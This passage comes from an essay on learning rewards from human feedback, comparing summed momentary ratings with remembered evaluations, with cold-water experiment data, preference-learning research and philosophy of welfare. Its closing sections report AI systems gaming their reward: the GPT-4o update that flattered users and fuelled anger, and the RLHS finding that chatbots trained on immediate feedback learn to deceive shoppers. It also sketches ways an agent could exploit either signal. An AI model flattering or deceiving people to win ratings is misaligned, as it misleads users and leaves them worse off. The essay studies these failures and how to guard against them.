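This procedure depends on people rating only the present moment. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021), a review, notes that using feedback as the reward assumes that people are rating the agent's current decision. People may instead praise a step for what it will lead to. Someone teaching a robot to leave a room might praise it for turning towards the door, reaching for the handle and opening the door, when they only want it to get outside. The return then counts one success three times, and the robot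 could earn more reward by repeatedly turning towards the door. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, describe algorithms that avoid this by treating feedback as an estimate of how much better an action was than the agent's usual behaviour.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Researchers often ask for comparisons because they assume that people find them easier to give than scores. The learner then works as follows:

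1. A person sees two recordings of the agent, A and B, and says which is better.
2. An additive reward model scores each recording by its return, $R=\sum_t \hat r(s_t,a_t)$.
3. The model converts the two returns into a probability of choosing A, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{R(B)-R(A)}}.$$

4. The learner adjusts $\hat r$ to make the choices that people actually made as probable as possible.
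5. The agent practises with $\hat r$ as its reward, exactly as before.

Step 2 contains the psychological claim that the person assesses each step independently and then computes an accurate, unweighted sum, as *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (2021) states explicitly.

Step 4 shows how little one comparison reveals. If the person chose A, the effect on the log-probability of raising the reward of any step in A is

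$$\frac{\partial \ln P}{\partial \hat r_t}=1-P,$$

which is the same for every step. The brilliant move and the idle second beside it get equal credit. The learner can tell them apart only if they also occur separately in other recordings. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, accept that comparisons do not determine the reward of each step, so they add a penalty for rewards that are large or that change quickly from one step to the next.

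Comparisons also often fail to show whether an extra step is worth having, because researchers usually show people recordings of equal length. Adding the same constant to every step's reward then changes both returns equally and leaves the predicted choices the same. But the constant matters when the agent can decide how long an episode lasts. For example, the agent will try to finish quickly if each ordinary step gives a reward of −1 and prolong the episode if each gives +1. Only comparisons between episodes of different lengths, such as the cold-water trials, can show whether an extra step is worth having.

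### The cold-water choices as training data

Let $r_{14}$ be the reward for a second with a hand in water at 14 °C, and $r_{15}$ the reward for a second in the slightly warmer water. (The water warmed gradually, so $r_{15}$ is an average over the last 30 seconds.) The long trial L contains everything in the short trial S, so the shared minute cancels:

$$R(L)-R(S)=(60\,r_{14}+30\,r_{15})-60\,r_{14}=30\,r_{15}.$$

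Of the 32 students, 22 chose to repeat the long trial. The probability of that result is proportional to $P^{22}(1-P)^{10}$, which is highest at $P=22/32$. Putting this into the formula gives

$$30\,r_{15}=\ln\frac{22}{10}\approx 0.79,\qquad r_{15}\approx +0.026 \text{ per second}.$$

The learner infers that mildly painful water is good. It infers nothing about the colder water, because $r_{14}$ has dropped out, and a penalty on large rewards would set $r_{14}$ close to zero. If being out of the water also scores zero, an agent that maximises this reward will keep the hand in the warmer water for as long as it is allowed to.

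The fitted model also makes an implausible prediction. If the mild stretch lasted five minutes instead of 30 seconds, the difference in return would be ten times as large, and the model would predict that 99.96% of people prefer the longer trial. In Read and Loewenstein's ice-water study, however, people accepted fewer offers as the immersion got longer.

With 32 students, the 95% confidence interval for $30\,r_{15}$ runs from about 0.04 to 1.54. With the replication included (46 of 69 choices in all), the estimate is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$, or +0.023 per second, with an interval from about 0.2 to 1.2.

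Fitting one reward to all the students also hides a difference between them. When the groups are fitted separately, the reward is +0.048 per second for the 21 who felt clear relief in the warmer water and −0.006 for the other 11. The formula treats this difference between people as uncertainty within one typical person. *PrefMoE* (2026) addresses this problem in robotics by modelling differences between raters, on the grounds that large pools of comparisons rarely come from one consistent source.

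The sign of the learned reward also depends on how the researcher asks. Almost everyone who only read descriptions of the two trials chose the shorter one. If that meant 19 in 20, the same calculation would give $\ln(1/19)/30\approx -0.098$ a second, and the agent would take the hand out at once. Engineers can therefore change the learned reward by changing the question, without changing the model. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* looped its videos endlessly and set no time limit, partly to weaken the peak-end effect. That should help with short recordings of a robot, but people can't replay an experience such as a holiday in the same way.

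### Requiring discomfort to count as bad

An engineer who knows that cold water hurts could forbid positive rewards for it. If $r_{15}\le 0$, the difference $30\,r_{15}$ is at most zero, so the model can't give the long trial more than a 50% chance. The observed choices become more probable as $P$ rises towards 22/32, so the constrained model fits best at $P = 50\%$, where $r_{15}=0$ and the model assigns no penalty to the pain.

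Using the students' own ratings gives the same result. If the return is $-k$ times the summed discomfort, the long trial scores $210k$ lower, and the best non-negative $k$ is zero, which predicts 50:50 choices. The unconstrained model makes the 32 choices about 10 times as probable as the 50:50 model does, and all 69 choices about 50 times as probable. More data of this kind would increase these ratios, because an additive model with negative rewards for pain satisfies temporal monotonicity by construction, and most of the students' choices violated it.

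Some newer models score more than the sum of rewards, but not all of them escape this limit. Bradley Knox and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), found that people's choices between short recordings depended on the value of the starting and ending states as well as the rewards along the way. They proposed a regret model, which scores each action by how far it falls short of the best available one. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, reports that this model may predict people's choices better than summed reward. But an action cannot beat the best available one, so each score is zero or negative. If pain counts as bad, 30 more seconds of it cannot raise the total, so the regret model also gives the longer experience at most a 50:50 chance of being chosen.

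Giving the final state its own value removes the limit. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) scores a recording by its summed reward plus $V(s_T)$, a value for the state in which it stops. The cold-water difference becomes $30\,r_{15}+V_{15}-V_{14}$. If a second in the warmer water is worth −0.05, an invented figure, explaining the choices requires $V_{15}-V_{14}\approx 0.79+1.5=2.29$. *SP3O* (2026) makes a similar point about summed reward, that people may prefer a recording for its last state and action. This makes sense for a robot, because one that stops a step from its goal is about to succeed. But both cold-water trials ended with the hand coming out, so a higher value for the warmer ending would probably reflect how students remembered the trial, and an engineer would be wrong to read it as a forecast of future reward.

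### Scoring the episode as a whole

The simplest model of a whole episode uses the peak-end rule, scoring the episode as $-k$ times the average of its worst and last discomfort ratings. These averages were about 8.4 for the short trial and 7.0 for the long one. The observed 69% preference for the long trial corresponds to log-odds of 0.79, so $1.4k=0.79$ and $k\approx 0.56$. The model fits this preference while still treating higher discomfort ratings as worse.

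The table gives each model's prediction for the real trials and for a hypothetical trial in which the mild stretch lasts five minutes and ends at the same level of discomfort.

| Model | Fitted value | Choose long trial (30 s extra) | Choose long trial (5 min extra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | $r_{15}=+0.026$ | 69% | 99.96% |
| Additive, pain never good | $r_{15}=0$ | 50% | 50% |
| Additive plus final-state value | $r_{15}=-0.05$ (assumed), $V_{15}-V_{14}=2.29$ | 69% | Below 0.001% |
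| Peak-end | $k=0.56$ | 69% | 69% |

Three of the models fit the real trials equally well, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them, but they make completely different predictions for a five-minute mild stretch. The peak-end prediction is hard to believe, since people would presumably notice the duration if the stretch were long enough. An experimenter could tell the models apart by varying only the length of the mild stretch.

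A model can also learn which moments matter. Its score is then

$$R=\sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t,\qquad \sum_t w_t=1,$$

where the weights come from the data and may depend on the whole episode. Even equal weights, which give the mean, are enough for the cold-water choices. The difference between the trials is then $(r_{15}-r_{14})/3$, so the choices require $r_{15}$ to exceed $r_{14}$ by about 2.4. Rewards of −8 and −5.6 satisfy this, and so do −1 and +1.4. Because the weights add up to one, a constant added to every reward cancels in every comparison, whatever the lengths. A weighted model can therefore represent warmer water as the lesser of two evils, but the choices alone never show that it is an evil.

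### Which step the agent should improve

Whole-episode models predict choices better in cases like this, but they give the agent a less useful signal. The five-minute examination from earlier has invented pain ratings of 4, 6, 8, 3 and 3. The table shows how much the sum and the peak-end average would each improve if the agent reduced the pain in a single minute by one point. The last column gives a peak-end reward for each minute, calculated by scoring the episode as if it had ended after that minute and taking the change from the previous minute's score.

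| Minute | Pain | Gain in sum | Gain in peak-end average | Peak-end reward for the minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | −4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | +2.5 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With the sum, the same reduction in pain earns the same reward in any minute. With the peak-end score, an agent that halved the pain in the second minute would earn nothing for it. The rewards in the last column add up to the right total, −5.5, but they differ between equally painful minutes. Minute 4 earns +2.5 because the pain dropped, while minute 5 earns 0 because it stayed level. An agent that sees the current pain but not the worst pain so far cannot make sense of the difference.

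Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, were among the first to build reward models with this kind of memory. They cite the peak-end rule as one reason a person's assessment of a moment may depend on earlier ones. Their model carries a hidden state from step to step, learns from a single score for each episode, and passes both the reward and the hidden state to the agent. A program produced all the scores, so the experiments test the method but not whether people's assessments depend on earlier moments.

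In one task, the agent had to collect a key before a treasure was worth anything, and its observations did not show whether it had the key. The table gives the mean squared errors of three models on that task.

| Model | Error in episode score | Error in step reward |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts the episode score only | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, predicts a reward for each step | 0.39 | 0.001 |

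The model trained to predict only the episode score did so with the lowest error, but its step rewards, which the researchers recovered by the subtraction in the earlier table, were barely better than those of a model with no memory. Training the model to produce step rewards made them ten times better and barely reduced its accuracy on the episode score. Agents that could not see the hidden state did badly even when they received the true reward.

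### Learned weights, from 2023 to 2026

The best-known model with learned weights is the Preference Transformer (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023). It uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models, to compute a reward for each step from everything that came before it, and a weight for each step from the whole recording. The researchers justify the weights by citing Kahneman's finding that people are sensitive to remarkable moments. They compared between 100 and 1,000 pairs of recordings themselves for each set of training data, then trained agents on the results. The table gives average scores for three groups of tasks.

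| Tasks | Additive model | Preference Transformer | True task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a four-legged robot through mazes | 20.2 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopping and walking | 62.4 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Moving objects with a robot arm | 72.8 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

The weights rose sharply at events such as the maze robot turning towards its goal or flipping over. It is unknown whether they also match the peaks and endings that shape human memory, because nobody rated the recordings moment by moment. The improvement may come from the memory in the rewards as much as from the weights. A model with memory and equal weights scored 24.3 in the mazes and 71.0 in hopping and walking, so memory alone accounts for little of the improvement in the mazes and part of it in hopping and walking.

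During training, the agent receives the reward for its latest step without the weight, so it maximises an unweighted sum even though the weights help to explain people's choices. For the cold water, its behaviour would depend on the undetermined constant. With rewards of −8 and −5.6 it would take the hand out, and with −1 and +1.4 it would leave it in. *PrefMMT* (2024), a later model that analyses situations and actions separately before combining them, also uses only the last reward in a sliding window.

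Gao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that an additive learner's rewards were almost flat within each recording, as expected from the equal credit in step 4. They instead used a single expert demonstration of the task to set the weights, giving more weight to steps that resembled it. With 200 comparisons, their agents succeeded in 69% of attempts on average across eight robot-arm tasks, against 42% for the additive learner and 39% for the Preference Transformer. The Preference Transformer was designed to improve on the additive learner but did slightly worse, so learned weights do not reliably help when there are few comparisons.

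Gao and colleagues describe only one experiment, a smaller one, as using real human labels. In it, their method closed a box in 56% of attempts and swept an object into a hole in 70%, compared with 19% and 39% for the Preference Transformer. They did not report results for the plain additive learner on these labels. Because the weights measure similarity to an expert, the result shows that unequal weights can help an agent, but it is little evidence of how people weigh moments.

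*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) draws on the peak-end rule to interpret a different signal, the moment when a person interrupts a robot. One version of the method assumes that the robot's behaviour improved up to some hidden peak and then got worse until the interruption. This is plausible for robots, but the peak-end rule gives it little support, because the rule is about which moments count in a judgment, not the order in which good and bad moments occur.

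The additive model still works when single steps show what people prefer. Nayak and colleagues collected 350 human comparisons between recordings of a simulated off-road vehicle and added the learned reward to an existing task reward. Vehicles reached the goal in 77.5% of runs, compared with 67.5% on the task reward alone. Each pair of recordings had the same start, goal and obstacles, and the task reward already rewarded arrival and penalised collisions. The comparisons only had to convey how people like a vehicle to drive, such as how much room to leave around an obstacle, which single steps show well.

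### Agents trained on both kinds of feedback

Ji and Chen used momentary ratings from 50 people, who each watched an agent learn three computer games and rated it by moving a continuous control between −1 and 1. One learner fitted a reward directly to these ratings. The other converted them into comparisons by pairing each of ten consecutive ratings, about five seconds' worth, with every other, for a total of 45 pairs. It treated differences of less than 5% of the scale as ties.

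The researchers compared ratings only within five seconds because the ratings drifted. Near-identical behaviour received very different ratings at different times, perhaps because people praise exploration early on and later expect results. The short comparisons remove most of the drift, but they also remove the overall level of the ratings, so the learner can infer which parts of a stretch of play were better but not whether the whole stretch was good or bad.

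For the 15 people with the highest scores on cognitive tests, comparisons produced better agents than direct fitting in all three games. With all 50 people, comparisons did slightly worse than direct fitting in one game. Combining the 50 learned models by vote produced the best agents, which beat agents trained on expert-designed rewards in two games. All of this feedback came from momentary ratings. The experiment shows that the way a learner uses those ratings matters, but it doesn't show whether remembered evaluations of a whole game would have trained better or worse agents.

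Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared judgments of whole recordings with scores for single moments. They trained agents in ten simulated environments on six kinds of feedback, including a 1–10 rating of a 50-step recording, a comparison of two recordings, and a score for a typical situation and action. Scores and comparisons of single moments generally produced the best agents, and they lost less accuracy than ratings and comparisons of recordings when the researchers added errors.

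All these judgments came from simulated raters. The program computed both the ratings and the comparisons of recordings from the sum of the true rewards, so the two kinds of feedback agree by design. Metz and colleagues therefore measured how efficiently each format conveys the same opinion. The simulation does not include cases where the formats convey different opinions because people's summed ratings and memories favour different episodes.

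Simulated raters can also make the additive model look better than it is. Kim and colleagues tested their models on preferences from people and from a program that always preferred the recording with the higher summed reward. The additive learner did better with the program on some of the easier tasks. The program and the people often disagreed, partly because the program did not account for which way the maze robot was facing.

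Longer recordings should bring people's judgments closer to remembered evaluations, but they make it harder for the learner to divide credit among the many steps. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), which uses simulated comparisons of entire episodes, attributes some of the noise in its results to this difficulty. Short clips reduce the difficulty but cut the episode in arbitrary places, so a clip rarely ends where an event does. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies an intermediate case, in which an agent gets one signal for each of several segments, as when people give a thumbs up or down to each part of a drive.

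An experiment could compare the two signals directly using episodes like the cold-water trials. A program would run participants through pairs of mildly unpleasant tasks of different lengths. Some participants would rate the experience every few seconds, and others would only choose afterwards which task to repeat. One agent would learn to run the tasks from the ratings and another from the choices, and new participants would then go through the tasks each agent produced. If the additive calculation is right, the agent trained on choices would make its tasks longer.

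## Which signal to fit, and for what purpose

A hospital might collect patients' ratings to predict how many will return for another examination, or to find a less painful way to do it. Anyone who builds a reward learner must also choose between predicting people's choices and improving their experiences. The evidence for remembered evaluations bears only on prediction, because it comes from studies of what people chose or wished to repeat.

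Counting choices cannot show which rating better measures how well an experience went. Testing a measure of welfare against choices assumes that people choose what is best for them, and the two sides disagree about that assumption. The amnesic patient's memory correctly predicts that he will use both toasters, although one gives him shocks. In *Back to Bentham*, Kahneman and colleagues conclude that evidence can refute the claim that people maximise utility. In their view, the cold-water students may have maximised remembered utility, but they did not maximise experienced utility.

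### The case for the sum

Kahneman and colleagues suggest treating total utility as what a benevolent planner would want to maximise for other people, with every moment counting equally. Equal weights matter most for activities that feel good at once but do a lot of harm later, including many self-destructive habits. People deciding whether to start such an activity tend to give the later harm too little weight, and adding up all the moments equally corrects this.

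Suppose an evening brings one hour of pleasure rated +8, followed by ten hours of mild misery rated −1. The sum is 8 − 10 = −2, but the average of the peak and the end is +3.5, so the person may remember a good evening and repeat it. By the sum, the evening is worthwhile only if the pleasure is more than ten times as intense as the misery. Kahneman and colleagues suspect that duration neglect helps explain why some addicts do not regret their addiction.

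Natural selection gives a reason to distrust memory as a measure of welfare, because it favours animals that survive and reproduce, whether or not they enjoy their lives. Rats that receive repeated electric shocks become more afraid when the shocks are stronger, but not when they last longer. A memory that works this way may be good enough for avoiding danger, but it is a poor record of how much the animal suffered. Kahneman writes in *Objective happiness* that evaluations which ignore duration "can yield absurd preferences".

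People can also be wrong about how well their own lives have gone. *Preferring more pain to less* (2013), a philosopher's blog post, gives the example of someone whose loved ones secretly ridicule him. His life is worse than he thinks, even if he never finds out. If mistakes about past suffering are similar, a patient who remembers a long examination favorably still suffered more in it than he thinks.

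Forecasts are no more reliable than memories as a guide to welfare. Kahneman and Sugden (2005), in *Experienced utility as a standard of policy evaluation*, note that people underestimate how much they will adapt to new circumstances and exaggerate the importance of whatever they are thinking about. They therefore explore whether governments could judge policies by measured experience instead of by surveys of what people say they would prefer.

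None of this implies that a planner should overrule people. Kahneman and colleagues reject the common argument that interfering is wrong because people generally know what is good for them, but they think there are better arguments against it, such as the value of freedom and the risk that power will be abused. An engineer could use summed ratings to work out which holiday would go best and still let the traveller choose another.

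### The case for the person's own judgment

The philosopher Anna Alexandrova (2005) argues in *Subjective Well-Being and Kahneman's 'Objective Happiness'* that momentary ratings leave out what people learn only afterwards. In one of her examples, someone is delighted by a rival's failure and later ashamed of the delight. The shame would lower the later ratings, but the sum could still count the episode as a happy one. If the delight was worth +6 for three hours and the shame −2 for one hour, the sum would be 18 − 2 = 16. The person may want the delight not to count at all, but no later rating can remove it from the sum.

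Her other examples concern values and facts. A mountaineer may decide after a long, gruelling expedition that it was as good as life gets, whatever the ratings were at the time. A woman who has been happy for years may find out that her partner was only using her. She may then reasonably decide that those were not good years, although every rating she gave during them was sincere.

Alexandrova's main argument is that researchers ask people about their well-being because they consider each person the best judge of it, so ignoring a judgment that the person has reconsidered defeats the purpose of asking. She accepts that overall judgments can be unreliable, citing findings that reported life satisfaction changes with the weather and the order of the questions. She concludes that the sum of momentary ratings is the right measure in some situations, and that identifying them takes ethical as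 well as scientific judgment.

Alexandrova's argument is a good one for judgments that use new information or express the person's values, but it does little to support the cold-water choice. The students had learned nothing new about the longer trial when they chose it, and the one who muttered that his choice made little sense did so after comparing the durations. His considered judgment seems to have matched the sum of the momentary ratings. A mark on a 10-centimetre line an hour after an examination and a mountaineer's reflections ten years later are both remembered evaluations, but the argument mainly supports the second. Most of the data available to a reward learner would be of the first kind.

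### Is preferring the longer pain an error?

In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether a surgeon who has finished a painful procedure should stop at once or let the pain tail off, so that the patient will remember it as less bad. He thinks she should stop at once. He suggests that pain is bad in itself, whoever feels it and whenever it comes, so there should be as little of it as possible.

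Broome thinks pleasure is different from pain, because enjoyment is valuable for the person who has it, so we value it as she does. If a concertgoer would rather leave after the best piece than stay for pleasant but less exciting music, she should have the shorter concert, even though the longer one has the higher sum of momentary pleasure. He finds the same asymmetry in views about having children. Most people think a couple have a duty not to have a child whose life would be full of pain, but many see no duty to have a child who would enjoy life.

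An engineer who followed Broome would use the sum of momentary ratings for pain and the person's own evaluation for pleasure. This is hard to apply to mixed experiences such as the mountaineer's. Her pain would count as bad whatever she thought of it, and her enjoyment would count as she valued it, but Broome gives no common scale for weighing the two. He also concedes that the evidence suggests this asymmetry between pain and pleasure cannot be made coherent.

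Beardman (2000), in *The choice between current and retrospective evaluations of pain*, rejects Broome's explanation and doubts the intuition behind it. She offers several other interpretations of the cold-water results and argues that each introduces a different value relevant to what the surgeon should do. *Our choice between actual and remembered pain and our flawed preferences* (2000) supports her with evidence from pain science and agrees that a false memory of pain need not make later preferences irrational. Perrett (1999), in *Preferring more pain to less* (an article with the same title as the blog post), argues that the results create no serious ethical dilemma for doctors, though they may upset some common assumptions about pain.

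A student who simply wanted a gentler memory made no mistake, but the students' comparisons suggest that many misjudged the pain itself. On scales where negative numbers meant that the short trial was worse, their ratings averaged −0.91 for overall discomfort, −0.91 for coldness at the worst moment and −1.12 for difficulty of coping. Kahneman and colleagues call these judgments "simply wrong" in the cold-water paper. That is fair for coldness, but less clear for overall discomfort, which a student could take to mean how bad a typical moment was.

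### Informed consent

The cold-water paper ends with a problem for doctors. Suppose a doctor could add a few minutes of diminishing pain to a procedure, with no benefit except a better memory of it. Kahneman and colleagues think it safe to assume that few patients would agree in advance. Yet their results imply that patients who had been through both versions would generally prefer to repeat the longer one. People usually trust first-hand experience over a description, which favours the second preference. But that preference comes from a way of judging that ignores duration, so the researchers doubt there is a simple answer to which preference should count.

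An experiment could make the problem easier by having patients go through both versions, learn how long each had lasted, and then choose again. If most still preferred the longer one, their preference would deserve much more weight, because they would have experienced both versions and known how long each lasted. Nobody offered the 1993 students this second choice.

Colonoscopy differs from the imagined case because a better memory might bring patients back for an examination that protects their health. Redelmeier and colleagues found only weak evidence of this effect. If it is real, the extra discomfort would bring a medical benefit, and patients routinely consent to discomfort for that reason. The doctor could tell patients beforehand about the extra minutes and the reason for them, though this might weaken the effect by drawing attention to duration.

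Some ways of improving patients' memories of a treatment may add no pain. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that patients may remember a treatment more favorably if the pain eases in the room where they felt it, rather than after they move to a new setting. A hospital could test this by letting patients rest in the treatment room until the pain had gone. If this improved their memories, neither the summed ratings nor the patients' advance wishes would be a reason against it.

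### How an agent could exploit each signal

An agent that maximises remembered evaluations can raise its score without improving most of the experience, by focusing on the worst and last moments or by adding a period of milder pain to the end of a painful procedure. It can also alter the memory directly. A drug that made patients forget the procedure without dulling the pain would produce excellent evaluations but leave the summed pain unchanged.

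An agent that maximises summed momentary ratings might keep someone in a mildly pleasant conversation all evening, or end a colonoscopy before the doctor has seen the whole bowel. Using the mean would remove the reward for length, but the agent would then avoid following a highlight with anything less pleasant, and it could improve a painful episode's score by prolonging it with milder pain.

Neither signal captures harm that comes after the last rating, so an agent can please people while they are giving ratings and leave them worse off afterwards. In principle, total utility includes this later harm, but only if someone keeps collecting ratings for long enough will the measured sum include it too.

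### Chatbots that please now

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

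The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions. In a passage quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI describes this signal as often useful. The company thinks that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news summary, reports that some testers had noticed that the model seemed slightly off, but users in a trial comparing it with the old version rated it well, and the company went ahead with the update.

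A thumbs-up is only loosely similar to a momentary rating. Users give it during a longer exchange, before they know how things will turn out, but they are judging a reply, not reporting how they feel. Many users never click, so the record has more gaps than a beeper study's. OpenAI also changed several things at once, and it explained its own mistake without publishing an experiment that isolates the cause. The episode is a plausible example of a short-term signal rewarding behaviour that people would later regret, but OpenAI's account doesn't show that a remembered evaluation of each conversation would have prevented it.

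Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this problem experimentally. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's judgments, often rewards what users expect to happen instead of what does happen. Let $s$ be the facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, and let $z$ be the user's state of mind after the conversation, which determines what the user buys. If $U(s,z)$ is how well the purchase turns out, the two kinds of feedback estimate

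$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim b(z)}\,[U(s,z)],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim P}\,[U(s,z)].$$

The first expectation uses the user's beliefs $b(z)$, which the chatbot can change, while the second uses an estimate $P$ of the facts that does not depend on what the chatbot told the user.

Suppose a user needs an 8K television and the shop has none. Liang and colleagues score a purchase that fails the requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and the cheapest suitable purchase as 1. If the chatbot is honest, the user buys nothing, and the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. If it lies and leaves the user 90% sure that the cheapest television has 8K, the foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the hindsight value is −1. Training on foresight therefore rewards a lie that training on hindsight would punish.

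Using a language model to play the user, the researchers trained one chatbot on feedback given straight after the simulated user's decision and another on feedback given after a simulated outcome. They then tested the two chatbots on 200 people, who each had to find a product meeting a given requirement in a simulated shop. Participants rated the service when they had decided, and again after the buyers among them had learned whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and a return counted as regret.

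| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

People could not tell the chatbots apart when they decided what to buy, but their second ratings differed by more than a point. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well the purchase turned out. Participants shopped with pretend requirements, so their regret may be milder or rarer than it would be with real money.

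Both ratings in this study were single overall judgments made after the conversation, so the study does not compare summed momentary ratings with a remembered evaluation. The later rating was better because the raters had more information. This supports Alexandrova's example of the deceived partner, whose later judgment is also better informed. It does not support relying on the cold-water students' memory, which added no new facts. An engineer who wanted the benefit of hindsight would have to delay the question until the consequences were visible, since delay alone would achieve nothing.

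### Comparing the options

Fitting one signal is easiest and may be enough for pure forecasting, but an agent that acts on people needs more than one. Engineers could fit both signals and examine the cases where they conflict. Or they could use remembered evaluations to forecast uptake, such as how many patients return, and use summed momentary ratings to limit how much pain the agent may cause to increase uptake.

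Suppose an agent chooses among four ways of carrying out an examination, with pain rated from 0 to 10 once a minute. All the numbers are invented. The peak-end average stands in for patients' memory. The share of patients who return is 80% minus 5 percentage points for each point of that average. The adjusted sum replaces each rating $u$ with $u^2/10$, which gives severe pain more weight relative to mild pain.

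| Plan | Pain in each minute | Sum | Adjusted sum | Peak-end average | Forecast return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 8, 9 | 17 | 14.5 | 9 | 35% |
| Standard | 4, 6, 8 | 18 | 11.6 | 8 | 40% |
| Gradual | 3, 4, 7, 5 | 19 | 9.9 | 6 | 50% |
| Padded | 4, 6, 8, 3, 3 | 24 | 13.4 | 5.5 | 52.5% |

An agent that minimised the raw sum of momentary ratings would choose the brisk examination, which hurts most while it lasts and has the lowest return rate. One that maximised remembered evaluations would choose the padded examination. Compared with the gradual plan, padding adds 5 points of pain per patient and raises the return rate by 2.5 percentage points, or 200 points of pain for each additional patient who returns. Moving from the standard to the gradual plan adds only 10 points per additional patient.

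With a limit of 20 on the raw sum, the agent would choose the gradual plan, because it has the highest forecast return among the three that qualify. A limit of 18 would give the standard plan, and a limit of 24 the padded one. Setting the limit therefore means judging how much pain a return visit is worth, and people should make that judgment openly instead of leaving it to whoever writes the code. In this example, a rough judgment would be enough, because the gradual plan is the best of the four if avoiding a point of pain is worth anywhere between 0.5 and 7.5 percentage points of return.

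The raw sum and the peak-end average rank the four plans in opposite orders, so they disagree about all six pairs. The adjusted sum and the peak-end average disagree about only two pairs, the padded plan against the standard one and the padded plan against the gradual one. These two conflicts deserve attention, because the other four came from treating the ratings as if they could be added.

No adjustment can remove the two that remain. Order does not affect the total, so engineers can sort each plan's minutes from worst to mildest. The padded plan becomes 8, 6, 4, 3, 3 and the gradual plan 7, 5, 4, 3. The padded plan is at least as painful in every position and has an extra minute of pain. Engineers could run this check automatically and send the pairs that fail it to patients, who would see the durations and choose. They would need to collect momentary ratings and remembered evaluations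 from separate groups, since giving the ratings can change later judgments.

A limit on summed pain would still allow the drug that erases memory, because the drug adds no pain, and a quick examination that missed a tumour. The hospital would have to rule out the drug directly and check the medical results as well. The limit also suits pain better than pleasure. If Broome is right, a concert should end when the listener wants it to, and a minimum on summed enjoyment would only make the agent add music that she doesn't want.

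A chatbot company could similarly use people's immediate reactions to forecast how much they will use an update, and withhold the update if their ratings drop too far once they have seen the consequences. If the limit were a drop of half a point, Liang and colleagues' first chatbot, whose rating dropped by 1.09, would fail, and the one trained on hindsight would pass.
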